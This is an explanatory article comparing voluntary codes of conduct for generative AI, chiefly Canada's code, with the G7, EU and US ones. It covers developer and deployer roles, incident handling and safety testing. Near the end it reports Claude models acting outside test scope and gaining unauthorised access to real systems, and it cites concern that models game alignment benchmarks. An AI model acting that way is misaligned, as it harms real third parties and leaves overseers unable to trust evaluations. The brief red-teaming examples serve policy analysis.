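# Voluntary codes of conduct for generative AI: what they ask, of which systems, and whether they work

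## What a voluntary code of conduct is, and which ones cover generative AI

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have drawn up several codes of conduct for the companies that build and run these systems, and have invited them to sign. A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that an organisation may sign or decline, and it sets no penalty for a breach. A signatory that breaches the code may still lose customers, and the breach may also violate an ordinary law.

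Voluntary codes appeal to governments because they are quick to introduce. In 2023, Canada launched its code less than two months after opening a consultation, while the AI bill that the code was supposed to lead up to sat in Parliament for more than two years and never passed. But a promise that nobody enforces may change nothing. The three questions to ask about any such code are therefore what its signatories agree to do, which systems it covers, and whether it has any effect.

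### Codes, laws, standards, policies and principles

People often use these words interchangeably. The practical problem of how to mark AI-generated pictures and recordings, so that people can tell them from real ones, helps to show how the words differ.

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges AI companies to support the detection of AI-generated content. Canada has no such rule for the makers of generative systems, as the Government of Canada acknowledged in *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a July 2026 discussion paper.

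A technical standard describes how to achieve a result. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has written a specification for attaching to a digital file a record of where it came from, what changes people made to it, and whether AI was involved. A specification doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. It becomes useful when a law, contract or code calls for a result and engineers need an agreed way to achieve it.

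A company can change its own policy at will. When Meta began labeling AI-generated content on its platforms, its systems also labeled images that someone had merely retouched. Critics complained that the label had become too broad to mean much, and Meta adjusted how it applied the policy without needing outside approval. A company that signs a government's code can ignore the code or withdraw from it, but cannot quietly change the text itself.

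The Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, which came out of the Université de Montréal in 2018, is a statement of ethical principles, including well-being, autonomy and equity. Anyone can sign it, as developers can sign a code of conduct, but a code goes further in specifying tasks and who will carry them out. Under Canada's code, for example, developers of publicly available systems commit to providing a free and reliable way to detect content their systems have generated, such as watermarking. Developers who don't want to make that commitment can choose not to sign.

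In practice, voluntary codes, company policies and laws often depend on one another. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to write their own policies, and the European code of 2025 is meant to help companies comply with a law. Signing a code also doesn't exempt a company from laws that already apply. The Government of Canada (2023) stated this when it published its code, giving the federal private-sector privacy statute as an example of a law whose requirements had not changed.

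### Developers, deployers and signatories

In May 2026 a car dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered by text message to buy back a Toronto man's car for $27,162.79. It discussed a higher counteroffer and set a time to close the deal. Nothing in the messages identified Quinn as a chatbot. The man found out when a salesman phoned to say that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. The dealership honoured the original offer after he went to the press, according to a Government of Canada discussion paper that uses the episode as a case study.

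The developer is the organisation that built Quinn, which means it chose the data, trained the model or assembled the system, and tested it. The dealership is the deployer, which puts the system into operation and controls its use. Canada's code calls the deployer a "manager", and the law firm MLT Aikins, in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, lists controlling access to a system and monitoring its operation among a manager's activities. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service.

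Developers and managers can fix different problems. A developer can test a model for errors before anyone uses it, but may never learn that a dealership has given its chatbot a human name. Canada's code therefore makes the manager responsible for making clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system.

A signatory is an organisation that has publicly committed itself to a code. Signatories to Canada's code include banks, software firms and the AI developer Cohere, as well as CNIB (a charity for blind people), the Council of Canadian Innovators (a business association) and the body that regulates real-estate brokers in Quebec. The government encourages other organisations to adopt the measures that signatories have committed to.

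The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gave ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of the systems the code was meant for. The code's commitments apply only to companies that sign it, and as of June 2026 none of the four companies behind those products was on the list of signatories.

### The codes from 2023 to 2026

The White House announced the first of them on 21 July 2023, under President Biden. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, including internal and external adversarial testing and public reports on what their models could and could not do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that where a commitment mentioned particular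 models, it covered only models more powerful overall than any then released. Those commitments therefore did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, which people were using that summer.

Canada followed with its own code on 27 September 2023. Its industry ministry wrote the code for any organisation that develops or manages a generative system with general-purpose capabilities, so both AI laboratories and customer-service companies can sign it. The measures fall under six principles: safety, transparency, accountability, validity and robustness, fairness and equity, and human oversight and monitoring. The code does not cover tools that do one low-risk job, such as correcting grammar.

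A month later, on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 issued an international code for organisations developing advanced AI systems. It contains eleven actions, from identifying risks to safeguarding the data that goes into a model. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began at its summit in Japan that May. The advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy keeps a chronology of the process in *Hiroshima AI Process*. Organisations take part by filing public reports through the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which opened its reporting portal in February 2025.

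At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen companies as the first signatories. The group was more international than the one the White House had assembled, with firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

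Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with industry and others, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code is for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of the most capable models. A company can follow the code to show that it meets duties the AI Act imposes on it anyway.

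The latest code is again American. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

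Both American texts allow for a law to replace them. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The 2026 accord includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In Europe, the statute came first, and the code fills in the detail. Canada had the most explicit plan to move from a code to a law, and its plan most clearly went wrong.

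### Canada's bridge to a law that never came

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA focused on "high-impact" systems in the private sector, those with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. ChatGPT was released five months later. By April 2023 the House of Commons had approved the bill's general purpose at second reading and sent it to a committee for study, but any rules for generative systems were still a long way off.

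The ministry wrote a code in the meantime. It consulted from early August to mid-September 2023 and heard from 92 respondents, including businesses, academics, civil society groups and members of the government's advisory council on AI. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched the code on 27 September, with immediate effect, a few days before the government was due to publish its summary of the responses. *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (Government of Canada, 2023) described the code as a "critical bridge" to the time when AIDA would come into force.

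The code would give companies clear guidelines they could use immediately, and regulations under AIDA would later deal with similar issues after a separate consultation. The government did not expect the bill to become law before 2024, so it knew the code would have to operate without it for a while. This plan made the code's lack of penalties look temporary. A company that expects binding rules has a practical reason to start early, since it will soon have to do much the same work anyway, but it loses that reason if the rules are no longer coming.

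Parliament was still considering C-27 in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed. Reviving AIDA would have required the Parliament elected later that year to start again with a new bill, as MLT Aikins explained. The code had no expiry date and remained in place. The ministry's list of frequently asked questions still describes AIDA as being before Parliament.

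On 4 June 2026 the new government released a five-year AI strategy called *AI for All*. The government had announced no new omnibus AI statute, according to the law firm Fasken's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), so AIDA has no direct successor. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* does not mention the voluntary code, although much of the document concerns public trust. The government promises privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, work on transparency, and a certification programme to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products.

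The consultation that followed suggests that the government has not retired the code, despite that silence. From 23 July to 23 September 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) invited comments on AI transparency under five headings: AI-generated content, people's knowledge that they are dealing with an AI system, information about how systems work, serious incidents, and the tracking of AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf). In the accompanying discussion paper, officials repeatedly cite the code as part of current policy, but they concede in the passage on incidents that it is "voluntary and not enforceable". Neither the strategy nor the consultation withdraws the code, amends it or makes any of it binding, so its status is the same as in September 2023, although the law that was supposed to follow has not.

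Two bills now before Parliament would legislate on small parts of what the code covers. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, includes rules against chatbots that deceptively pose as human, which overlap with what managers promise under the code. It would also require social media services to label synthetic content that viewers are likely to mistake for real content, but this duty would not apply to the companies whose systems generate it. For those companies, the code would remain the main statement of what the federal government expects. Bill C-36 deals with personal information, including its use in automated decisions.

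Some critics want much more than this. In his submission to the consultation, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called for a dedicated statute that would make AI companies disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data, and the demands for user data that they receive from governments and police. Geist argued in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) that Bill C-36 is unlikely to improve the transparency of automated decisions before 2030. The government has not committed to a particular outcome. The law firm Miller Thomson listed legislation, technical standards, procurement requirements and further voluntary codes among the options still open.

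## How a principle becomes a task for a named organisation

An employee cannot carry out a principle such as transparency until someone turns it into a specific task. Quinn, the dealership chatbot that a customer mistook for a human, can illustrate the steps.

The Government of Canada attached an intended outcome to each of the six principles in its code. For transparency, the outcome is that organisations publish enough information for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether the risks have been dealt with. The code also lists measures, which are closer to tasks than the outcomes are. Under one of them, an organisation that manages a system which could pass for a human commits to identifying it, clearly and prominently, as AI. A dealership has to turn that commitment into a daily practice, perhaps by starting every text conversation with a fixed sentence. An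 outsider then needs an indicator, a yes-or-no or numerical test, to judge whether the dealership kept its promise. Here the indicator is whether the first message identifies the sender as an AI system, and Quinn's did not.

A code can fail at any of these points. If it has no stated outcome, a company can carry out a measure in a way that helps nobody, for instance by telling customers they are dealing with a chatbot only after they have agreed a price. If it has no measures, each company decides for itself what transparency involves, and some will only publish a statement of good intentions on their website. If nobody turns a measure into a practice, the lawyer who approved the signature knows about it but the person who sets up the chatbot doesn't. And if there is no indicator, customers and officials can't tell which companies kept their word.

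AI codes tend to be strong on principles but weak on the specifics of carrying them out. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for AI ethics, describes a large gap between principles and practice, which widens because people interpret the components of each principle differently. Canada's 2023 code set out outcomes and measures, and suggestions for daily practice followed in 2024 and 2025, but none of these documents sets an indicator.

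### Three formats

Canada's code is essentially a table of eighteen measures, with four columns marked "Yes" or "No" to show whether each measure applies to developers or managers, and to all advanced systems or only those open to the public. The measures are brief. For example, developers commit to comparing their model's performance with "recognized standards", but the code doesn't list which standards count. *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, by University of Toronto policy researchers Baldridge and Sandhu, argues that companies would also interpret the data quality measure in different ways, because they have no industry or government standard to refer to.

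The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, each with a heading and some paragraphs of explanation. It names specific dangers to look for, including help with making biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but it doesn't divide the work between organisations that build a system and those that run it. Some of the actions, such as giving priority to AI that addresses climate change, global health and education, also have no point at which they are complete.

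The G7 governments left the last step to the OECD, which turned the eleven actions into a questionnaire. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, most of which organisations could answer in free text of any length. In May 2026 the OECD launched a replacement, which it said was partly meant to draw in smaller firms (OECD, 2026). *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 main questions, most with boxes to tick. Respondents first state whether they are model developers, application developers (which build products on top of models) or deployers. The OECD recommends that deployers answer 22 of the 31 questions.

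Tick-box answers are easier to compare than written ones, and they come close to being indicators. But a tick records only that a practice exists, not how well it works. A company that spends an afternoon on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm) ticks the same box as one that spends six months on it. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't verify the substance of the answers.

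The European code goes furthest in turning principles into specific tasks. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten commitments, each with a reference to the relevant parts of the AI Act and most with several numbered measures. Many of the measures set required contents and deadlines. For example, a company has to give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of its risk framework within five business days of approving it. The chapter even lists indicators of a "healthy risk culture", such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and staff using the internal reporting channels. The transparency chapter has only three measures, but it comes with a European Commission form on which providers record the information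 that the law requires.

| | Canada's code | G7 code with OECD questionnaire | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 principles, 18 measures | 11 actions, 31 main questions | 10 commitments, divided into measures |
| Who has the task | Developer, manager or both | Developers under the code; three roles in the questionnaire | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
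| What happens after an incident | Manager monitors and informs; developer records and updates | Organisations document and share information "as appropriate" | Provider reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What someone else can check | No set test | Published answers | Dates and required contents, mostly visible only to officials |

The European safety chapter can be this detailed because it is for a small number of very large operations. Canada's signatories include a charity, a bank and a real-estate regulator, and it would be hard to write a five-day deadline that made sense for all of them. Unlike the G7 code, though, Canada's table assigns responsibility for every measure, and it does so without narrowing the range of organisations the code can cover.

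### Who does what in Canada's code

The code assigns twelve measures to developers and five to managers for all advanced generative systems, whether or not the public can use them. Three measures apply to both groups: run a risk management framework, share information about risk with other firms in the supply chain, and assess the harm the system could foreseeably do. The nine only for developers are mostly jobs to finish before release, such as choosing training data and trying to break the model. Only managers have to monitor the system once it is running and identify it as AI if people could mistake it for a human. The code adds further measures for systems open to the public, most of them for developers.

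The *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry, wrote to accompany the code, gives the reasoning. Managers can't fix everything that is wrong with a model, but they are close to where people use it, and they decide how to configure and run it. One of ISED's examples is an organisation that uses AI to sort résumés. Such an employer usually can't retrain the model, but it knows what the job involves and can look at who is being turned down.

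Businesses and others had asked for something like this division. *What we heard*, ISED's summary of the 2023 consultation, reports that a number of participants found the distinction between "deployers" and "operators" unclear and wanted each firm's measures to match its place in the supply chain. The final code has only two categories, developers and managers.

Two roles may be too few, because many companies that sell AI products never trained a model. They rent access to someone else's and build a chatbot or search tool around it. ISED counts an organisation as a developer if it develops a system or any component of one, and accepts that a system may have several developers. A firm that built a chatbot on a rented model would therefore seem to have committed itself to all twelve developer measures, including the one on curating training data, which it may never have seen. The OECD's newer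 questionnaire handles this better by recommending the question about the sources of training data to model developers and leaving other organisations to answer it if it is relevant to them.

The managers' commitments also have two odd gaps. Managers commit to assessing foreseeable harm, but the measure on mitigating that harm applies only to developers. Managers' clearest commitment to act comes under a different principle, human oversight and monitoring, which concerns harm that appears once the system is in use. The second gap is that managers have no measures under fairness and equity. The employer sorting résumés has therefore made no specific promise about fairness, although its choice of what to screen for could produce unfair results even with a good model.

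### What the guides add for deployers

ISED's guide for managers fills some of these gaps. The ministry published it in March 2025, about seventeen months after the code, on the same day it announced six new signatories (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). The government's web page for the code lists no equivalent guide for developers, who have more than twice as many measures to carry out.

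The most useful advice is about what to do before buying a system, because a deployer has the most influence over a vendor before it commits to buying. ISED suggests requiring vendors to document the system's development, testing and known limitations, asking where the training data came from, looking into the vendor's past record, and making bias test results across different groups part of the purchasing criteria. The last of these gives the employer with the résumé system a fairness task after all, though as a suggestion rather than a commitment, since the employer can refuse to buy a system whose vendor can't produce the results.

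For the period after launch, the guide turns the single measure on monitoring into about a dozen possible steps. Deployers can open several feedback channels for users and for other people the system affects, such as the applicants whose applications go through a résumé sorter. They can track performance across demographic groups, set up a response team that knows when to escalate a problem, and agree in advance how to report problems to the developer. Under accountability, ISED recommends a written policy on when to switch a system off and a procedure for retiring it safely. Deciding this beforehand is sensible because the people who have to make the decision during an incident may well be the same people who would lose money from a shutdown.

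Operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications networks, had received their own guide six months earlier. The Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience's *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) was written by a group with members from BlackBerry, IBM, Thales Canada, ISED and the federal cyber security centre. It uses the four functions of an American risk framework (govern, map, measure and manage), whereas ISED's guide follows the code's principles one by one. An operator first sets policies and assigns responsibilities, then lists every use of AI in the organisation, including tools that staff have adopted without permission. It then tests those systems against metrics and acts on the results.

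This arrangement fits how infrastructure companies already manage other risks, but makes it hard to trace an action back to the measure in the code that it serves. The group got closer to indicators than ISED did, though. It says operators should define metrics, check whether their safeguards work, pay particular attention to risks that they find hard to quantify, and settle with each vendor who is responsible for what. But each operator still defines its own metrics, and the results go to the people inside and around the company who answer for the risk, so they are of little use to an outsider.

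ISED says its guide is not a checklist or a rigid set of steps. The infrastructure group went further, inviting organisations to apply "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them. So a company could skip every item in both guides without going against either.

### One incident, two organisations

Developers and deployers depend on each other most in the measures on incidents. The Government of Canada explains these measures in its frequently asked questions about the code, using the example of an AI system that gives inaccurate health advice.

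Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot built on another company's model, and the chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't. The pharmacy is the manager, so it has promised to watch for such errors, including through channels where customers and others can report problems. Once it learns of the error from a complaint, it may be able to fix part of the problem itself, for instance by sending all questions about combining medicines to a human pharmacist. If the fault seems to lie in the model, the government expects the pharmacy to tell the developer. The developer records the report in the database it has promised to maintain and updates the system as needed.

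The design makes sense. The pharmacy can act within the hour but sees only its own customers. The developer is slower, but it may have similar reports from a clinic and an insurer, and can recognise that seemingly isolated mistakes come from the same fault. If it corrects the model, businesses that never noticed the error benefit too.

If the developer never signed, the pharmacy can still do everything it promised, because its commitment is to inform the developer, restrict how people use the system, or both. But the developer has not promised under this code to read the message, record it or change anything. This is a realistic case, since the companies behind ChatGPT and the government's other examples had not signed by June 2026. A developer may still run a good reporting system to keep its customers or meet some other commitment, but the Canadian code gives the pharmacy no reason to count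 on it.

The pharmacy could fill the gap with a contract clause that requires the vendor to accept incident reports and answer them within a fixed time. A single pharmacy probably couldn't get a major AI company to agree to this, though a large bank probably could. Checking whether the vendor has signed the code would be easier, but ISED doesn't include this among the checks it suggests before a purchase.

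The arrangement can also fail if the developer signs but its customers don't. The developer could then satisfy the wording of the measure with an empty database of "reported incidents", since nobody has promised to report any.

Even with two willing signatories, the code does not define an incident or set a deadline, and it does not require either company to tell a public authority or the customer who took the medicines. The draft included a commitment to set up mechanisms for identifying and reporting adverse impacts, but according to Baldridge and Sandhu, the final text did not. They wanted the government to clarify how people should report harm and what redress they could get.

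Under the European safety chapter, by contrast, if the customer became seriously ill, the model's provider would have fifteen days from learning of its model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Samwald and colleagues list what the report must contain, including the chain of events, the harm and what the provider has done about it. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within sixty days of its resolution, so an official can check from the dates whether it has complied.

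Providers under this chapter also commit to looking for incidents rather than waiting for complaints. They review news and police reports, social media and incident databases, and tell the businesses that use their models how to report a problem. But the chapter covers only the most capable models and only serious incidents. If the customer checked with a doctor and never took the second medicine, the provider would have nothing to report within fifteen days, although it would have to mention a pattern of such near misses if one later turned out to be connected to a serious case. Canada's measures are vaguer, but they do cover mistakes that were caught in time.

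The G7 code is looser than either. Its action on problems after release uses the word "appropriate" five times in a heading and four sentences. The OECD's questionnaire has a question for deployers on whether they document the steps they take after an incident. The question that would have mattered more for the pharmacy, on whether an organisation has a way to exchange incident reports with others, is recommended to developers of models and applications, and to other organisations only "where relevant".

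### "Proportionate" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Much of the disagreement about voluntary codes is about words like "appropriate". The important ones in Canada's code are "proportionate", which occurs in three of the eighteen measures, and "reasonably foreseeable", which limits the harms a company has to assess.

The drafters had understandable reasons for using these words. Without "proportionate", a five-person firm with a customer-service bot would need the same safeguards as a company training large models. "Reasonably foreseeable" limits the possible harms a firm must assess, so that the assessment can be finished.

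A company's risk framework is supposed to be proportionate to the risk profile of its activities, but the company writes that profile itself. If it underestimates the danger, it will also do too little about it, and can honestly describe the result as proportionate. The same weakness is more worrying in the critical infrastructure guide. Operators choose which suggestions to follow partly according to their own tolerance for risk, but when a power company gets this wrong, its customers lose electricity.

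"Reasonably foreseeable" is familiar from negligence law, where a judge hears the evidence and decides what a company should have foreseen. Anyone who lets a chatbot discuss prices should foresee that it will sometimes offer the wrong one, but if Quinn's dealership had signed the code and disagreed, nobody would have had the job of settling the matter, because a voluntary code has no judge. ISED's guide helps a little by suggesting that companies sort risks by likelihood, severity and who would suffer, consider deliberate misuse as well as honest mistakes, and repeat the exercise regularly. The resulting list records what a company did foresee, and a company without one will find it awkward to claim that it could not have foreseen a harm.

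The European code keeps the flexible words but defines them. In its glossary, "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk in question, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. "Best practice" means whatever the providers of the most capable models accept as the best method at the time. Companies must also record why they chose a method and give the AI Office their reasons if it asks. An official can therefore compare a company with its competitors. This is an improvement, although it lets the industry set its own standard. If every provider tests badly, bad testing counts as best practice, and the reference to the state of the art is the only safeguard.

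### Mittelstadt's objection and the case for broad wording

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known argument against relying on principles, and it predates all of these codes. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI. Many had adopted principles close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Principles have worked tolerably well in medicine, but Mittelstadt argued that they work there because of conditions that AI development lacks.

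Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders. Over medicine's long history as a profession, doctors have rewritten their rules after terrible failures, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies have had generations to work out what a principle requires in a particular case. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but most software engineers are not licensed.

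The part of Mittelstadt's argument most relevant to codes of conduct is that someone has to turn a principle into more specific norms, and the norms into requirements for a particular system. At each stage they make choices that the principle doesn't settle, and each choice needs its own justification. Agreement on the principle therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the requirements. Two companies can commit to fairness, build systems that treat the same applicants differently, and each sincerely believe that it kept its promise. In Mittelstadt's view, broad agreement on principles can hide a disagreement that nobody has dealt with yet.

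This problem affects some measures in Canada's code more than others. The commitment to identify a chatbot as AI leaves little to argue about, because the drafters turned the principle into a specific task themselves. They also specified who is responsible for each measure, which most statements of principle don't do. But developers who commit to assessing and mitigating "biased output" still have to decide what counts as bias, which is the hard part. The code also doesn't change the other conditions on Mittelstadt's list. A signatory's main duties are still to its owners, and it doesn't lose a licence for breaking its commitments.

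ISED defends the broad wording as a deliberate choice that lets companies of different kinds and sizes apply the same code in a practical way. This is a serious argument for a code signed by both Cohere and a charity for blind people. Mittelstadt partly agrees, accepting that at best a vague concept leaves room to fit the requirement to the context. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers a more practical defence. Even vague principles can serve as criteria for an internal audit, in which a company's own reviewers examine a system before launch and treat any failure to meet a declared principle as a risk to analyse. This is a good use of a principle if the company wants to know the answer, but it doesn't help people outside the company much.

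Differences in company size justify flexible measures better than they justify missing indicators. Where the European drafters wanted to ask less of small companies, they mostly specified how. For example, a large provider needs a committee or an independent body to oversee its systemic risks, while a small one can give the job to a single board member. Canada could leave all eighteen of its measures as broad as they are and still ask every signatory how many days it usually takes to reply to a report of harm. A pharmacy and a bank could both answer, even if their answers differed, perhaps for good reasons. The certification programme that the government promised in June 2026 will need such questions, because a certifier needs grounds for refusing an applicant.

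## Safety: risk assessment, testing and outside audits

Eight of the eighteen measures in Canada's code concern safety in a broad sense: three under the safety principle, four under validity and robustness, and one, on outside audits, under accountability. The code's outcome for safety is that organisations assess a system's risks and take the steps "needed to ensure safe operation" before deploying it. A system is safe, in the usual sense, if it is unlikely to do people serious harm, but the outcome does not specify how unlikely that harm must be.

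A hypothetical example helps to distinguish security, robustness and reliability. A gas company's website has a customer-service chatbot built on another firm's model. Most customers ask about bills and appointments, but occasionally one writes that the kitchen smells of gas.

The chatbot is safe if it doesn't leave someone who smells gas sitting in the kitchen. It is secure if an outsider can't steal customer records through it or change its instructions. It is robust if it still recognises a report of a leak when the message is misspelled, half in French or tacked on to a question about a bill. It is reliable if it behaves the same way every time, even when that behaviour is dangerous, such as telling everyone who smells gas to relight the boiler.

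ISED calls a system valid when it performs as intended for the uses it was designed for, and robust when it does so across many situations, including unusual ones. Both definitions depend on what the company intended, so a gas company that never thought about leaks could honestly call its chatbot valid and robust.

### Assessing the chatbot

The first safety measure, an assessment of reasonably foreseeable harm, applies to both developers and managers. ISED suggests holding workshops with staff from customer service, legal, IT and other departments, and writing scenarios for different kinds of users. The gas company should also invite the engineers who attend leaks, because they know how frightened people describe a leak.

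The group might choose three harms, score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, and multiply the two scores, as many companies do.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot states the wrong amount for a bill | 5 | 1 | 5 | Copy figures directly from the billing system |
| Chatbot gives a customer's address to someone else | 2 | 4 | 8 | Require a login before any question about an account |
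| Chatbot treats a gas leak as a routine fault | 1 | 5 | 5 | Show the emergency number and connect the customer to a person |

This calculation gives a wrong bill the same priority as a missed gas leak, and nobody at the company would agree with that. The group could give severity more weight, or put any potentially fatal harm first, however unlikely. ISED offers no formula for combining likelihood and severity, so the company has to choose one.

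A risk assessment should leave a written record of the harms, their scores and the reasons for those scores. The biggest developers produce much longer records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. An outsider who disagrees can at least say which claim is mistaken. But a company that only wanted to satisfy a code's wording could list forty minor harms in a spreadsheet, rate a leak "unlikely" and make no further use of the assessment.

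### Safeguards, and how much risk is too much

Only developers commit to putting safeguards in place, but a gas company that runs a customer chatbot would be foolish not to do so too. The easiest way to meet the wording is to add small print under the chat window telling customers not to rely on the chatbot in an emergency, but someone who smells gas is unlikely to read it. Testing the system with and without a safeguard would show whether it works.

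Suppose instead that the company writes 500 messages from imaginary customers who smell gas, and the chatbot sends every one to the emergency line. A chatbot that missed one such message in 170 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing this test. If 600 real customers a year write in about a smell of gas, the company can't confidently rule out three or four missed leaks a year. To be just as confident of no more than one, it would need about 1,800 test messages without a failure, and even that assumes the test messages resemble what people type in a panic.

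Canada's code doesn't settle whether this much remaining risk is acceptable, so the company has to judge that itself. It might compare the chatbot with its telephone staff, who also make mistakes. It might decide to keep the model away from such messages and install a simple filter that sends any mention of a smell, hissing or dizziness straight to the emergency line. The filter would also send people with blocked drains there. Someone would have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real leak, since the code's standard of "proportionate" measures doesn't settle that either.

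The other codes give more detail on unacceptable risk, but little of it would help here. Under the G7 code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that, among other things, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The G7 leaders called such uses unacceptable but didn't define "substantial". Under the European safety chapter, each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable levels of model capability, and may go ahead only if it judges that the risk meets them. The Seoul commitments work in much the same way. The European criteria concern dangers on the scale of biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they would not cover a missed gas leak.

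A company that sets its own limit can loosen it later, but a limit set before testing is harder to fudge than one chosen once the results are in. The gas company could write down that it will not launch until the chatbot has handled 1,800 leak messages without a miss. A manager who wants to launch after three misses would then have to change a document that colleagues have already agreed to.

### Guidance, testing and benchmarks

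Developers also commit to telling the businesses that use their models how to use them appropriately and what they have done about risks. For a gas company that uses a model to answer customers, a good guide would say which languages the model handles badly and how often it loses track of its instructions in a long conversation. It is easy to check that a guide exists, but a developer could easily write a useless one that passes this check. Terms of service that forbid "safety-critical use" may protect the developer, but they won't stop the gas company's customers from writing in about leaks.

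Under validity and robustness, developers promise to use a wide variety of tests before deployment. ISED advises managers to run their own tests with realistic and difficult inputs, repeat them after significant updates, and verify critical outputs where errors could be serious. A test of ten thousand questions would still be poor if they were all well spelled and about bills. The evidence is the test questions, the results, and a note of which version of the system produced them.

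In red-teaming, a tester might pose as a customer's husband who has forgotten their new address, or hide an instruction in a photograph of a gas meter. A good red team logs what it tried, what worked and what the company then fixed. The red-teaming measure covers only identifying vulnerabilities, so a developer could launch without fixing any and still comply with it. The commitment to fix them is in the separate measure on safeguards.

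Tests can do harm too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Testers therefore need to make sure that their tests don't affect the real world.

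The measure on cyber risk applies to developers of all advanced systems and to managers of public ones. It mentions data poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in a model's training data. The chatbot's help pages are vulnerable in a similar way, since anyone who can edit them could change the emergency number. ISED suggests security testing, automated scanning, regular audits and a plan for responding to breaches. These produce many records, but the records may not cover the relevant risk. For example, an impressive-looking certificate for the company's network that predates the chatbot wouldn't cover the help pages.

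Benchmarking means running a model on a standard set of tasks and comparing its score with a norm or with other models. Scores are convenient evidence, but the developer chooses the benchmark, and a model that does very well on exam questions may still give very poor advice about a gas leak. Developers may also train models to do well on the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

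### What an outside audit examines

All the evidence so far comes from the company itself. Canada's code therefore also calls for developers of public systems to use "multiple lines of defence", including third-party audits before release. It doesn't define an audit, specify who counts as a third party or require anyone to publish the result.

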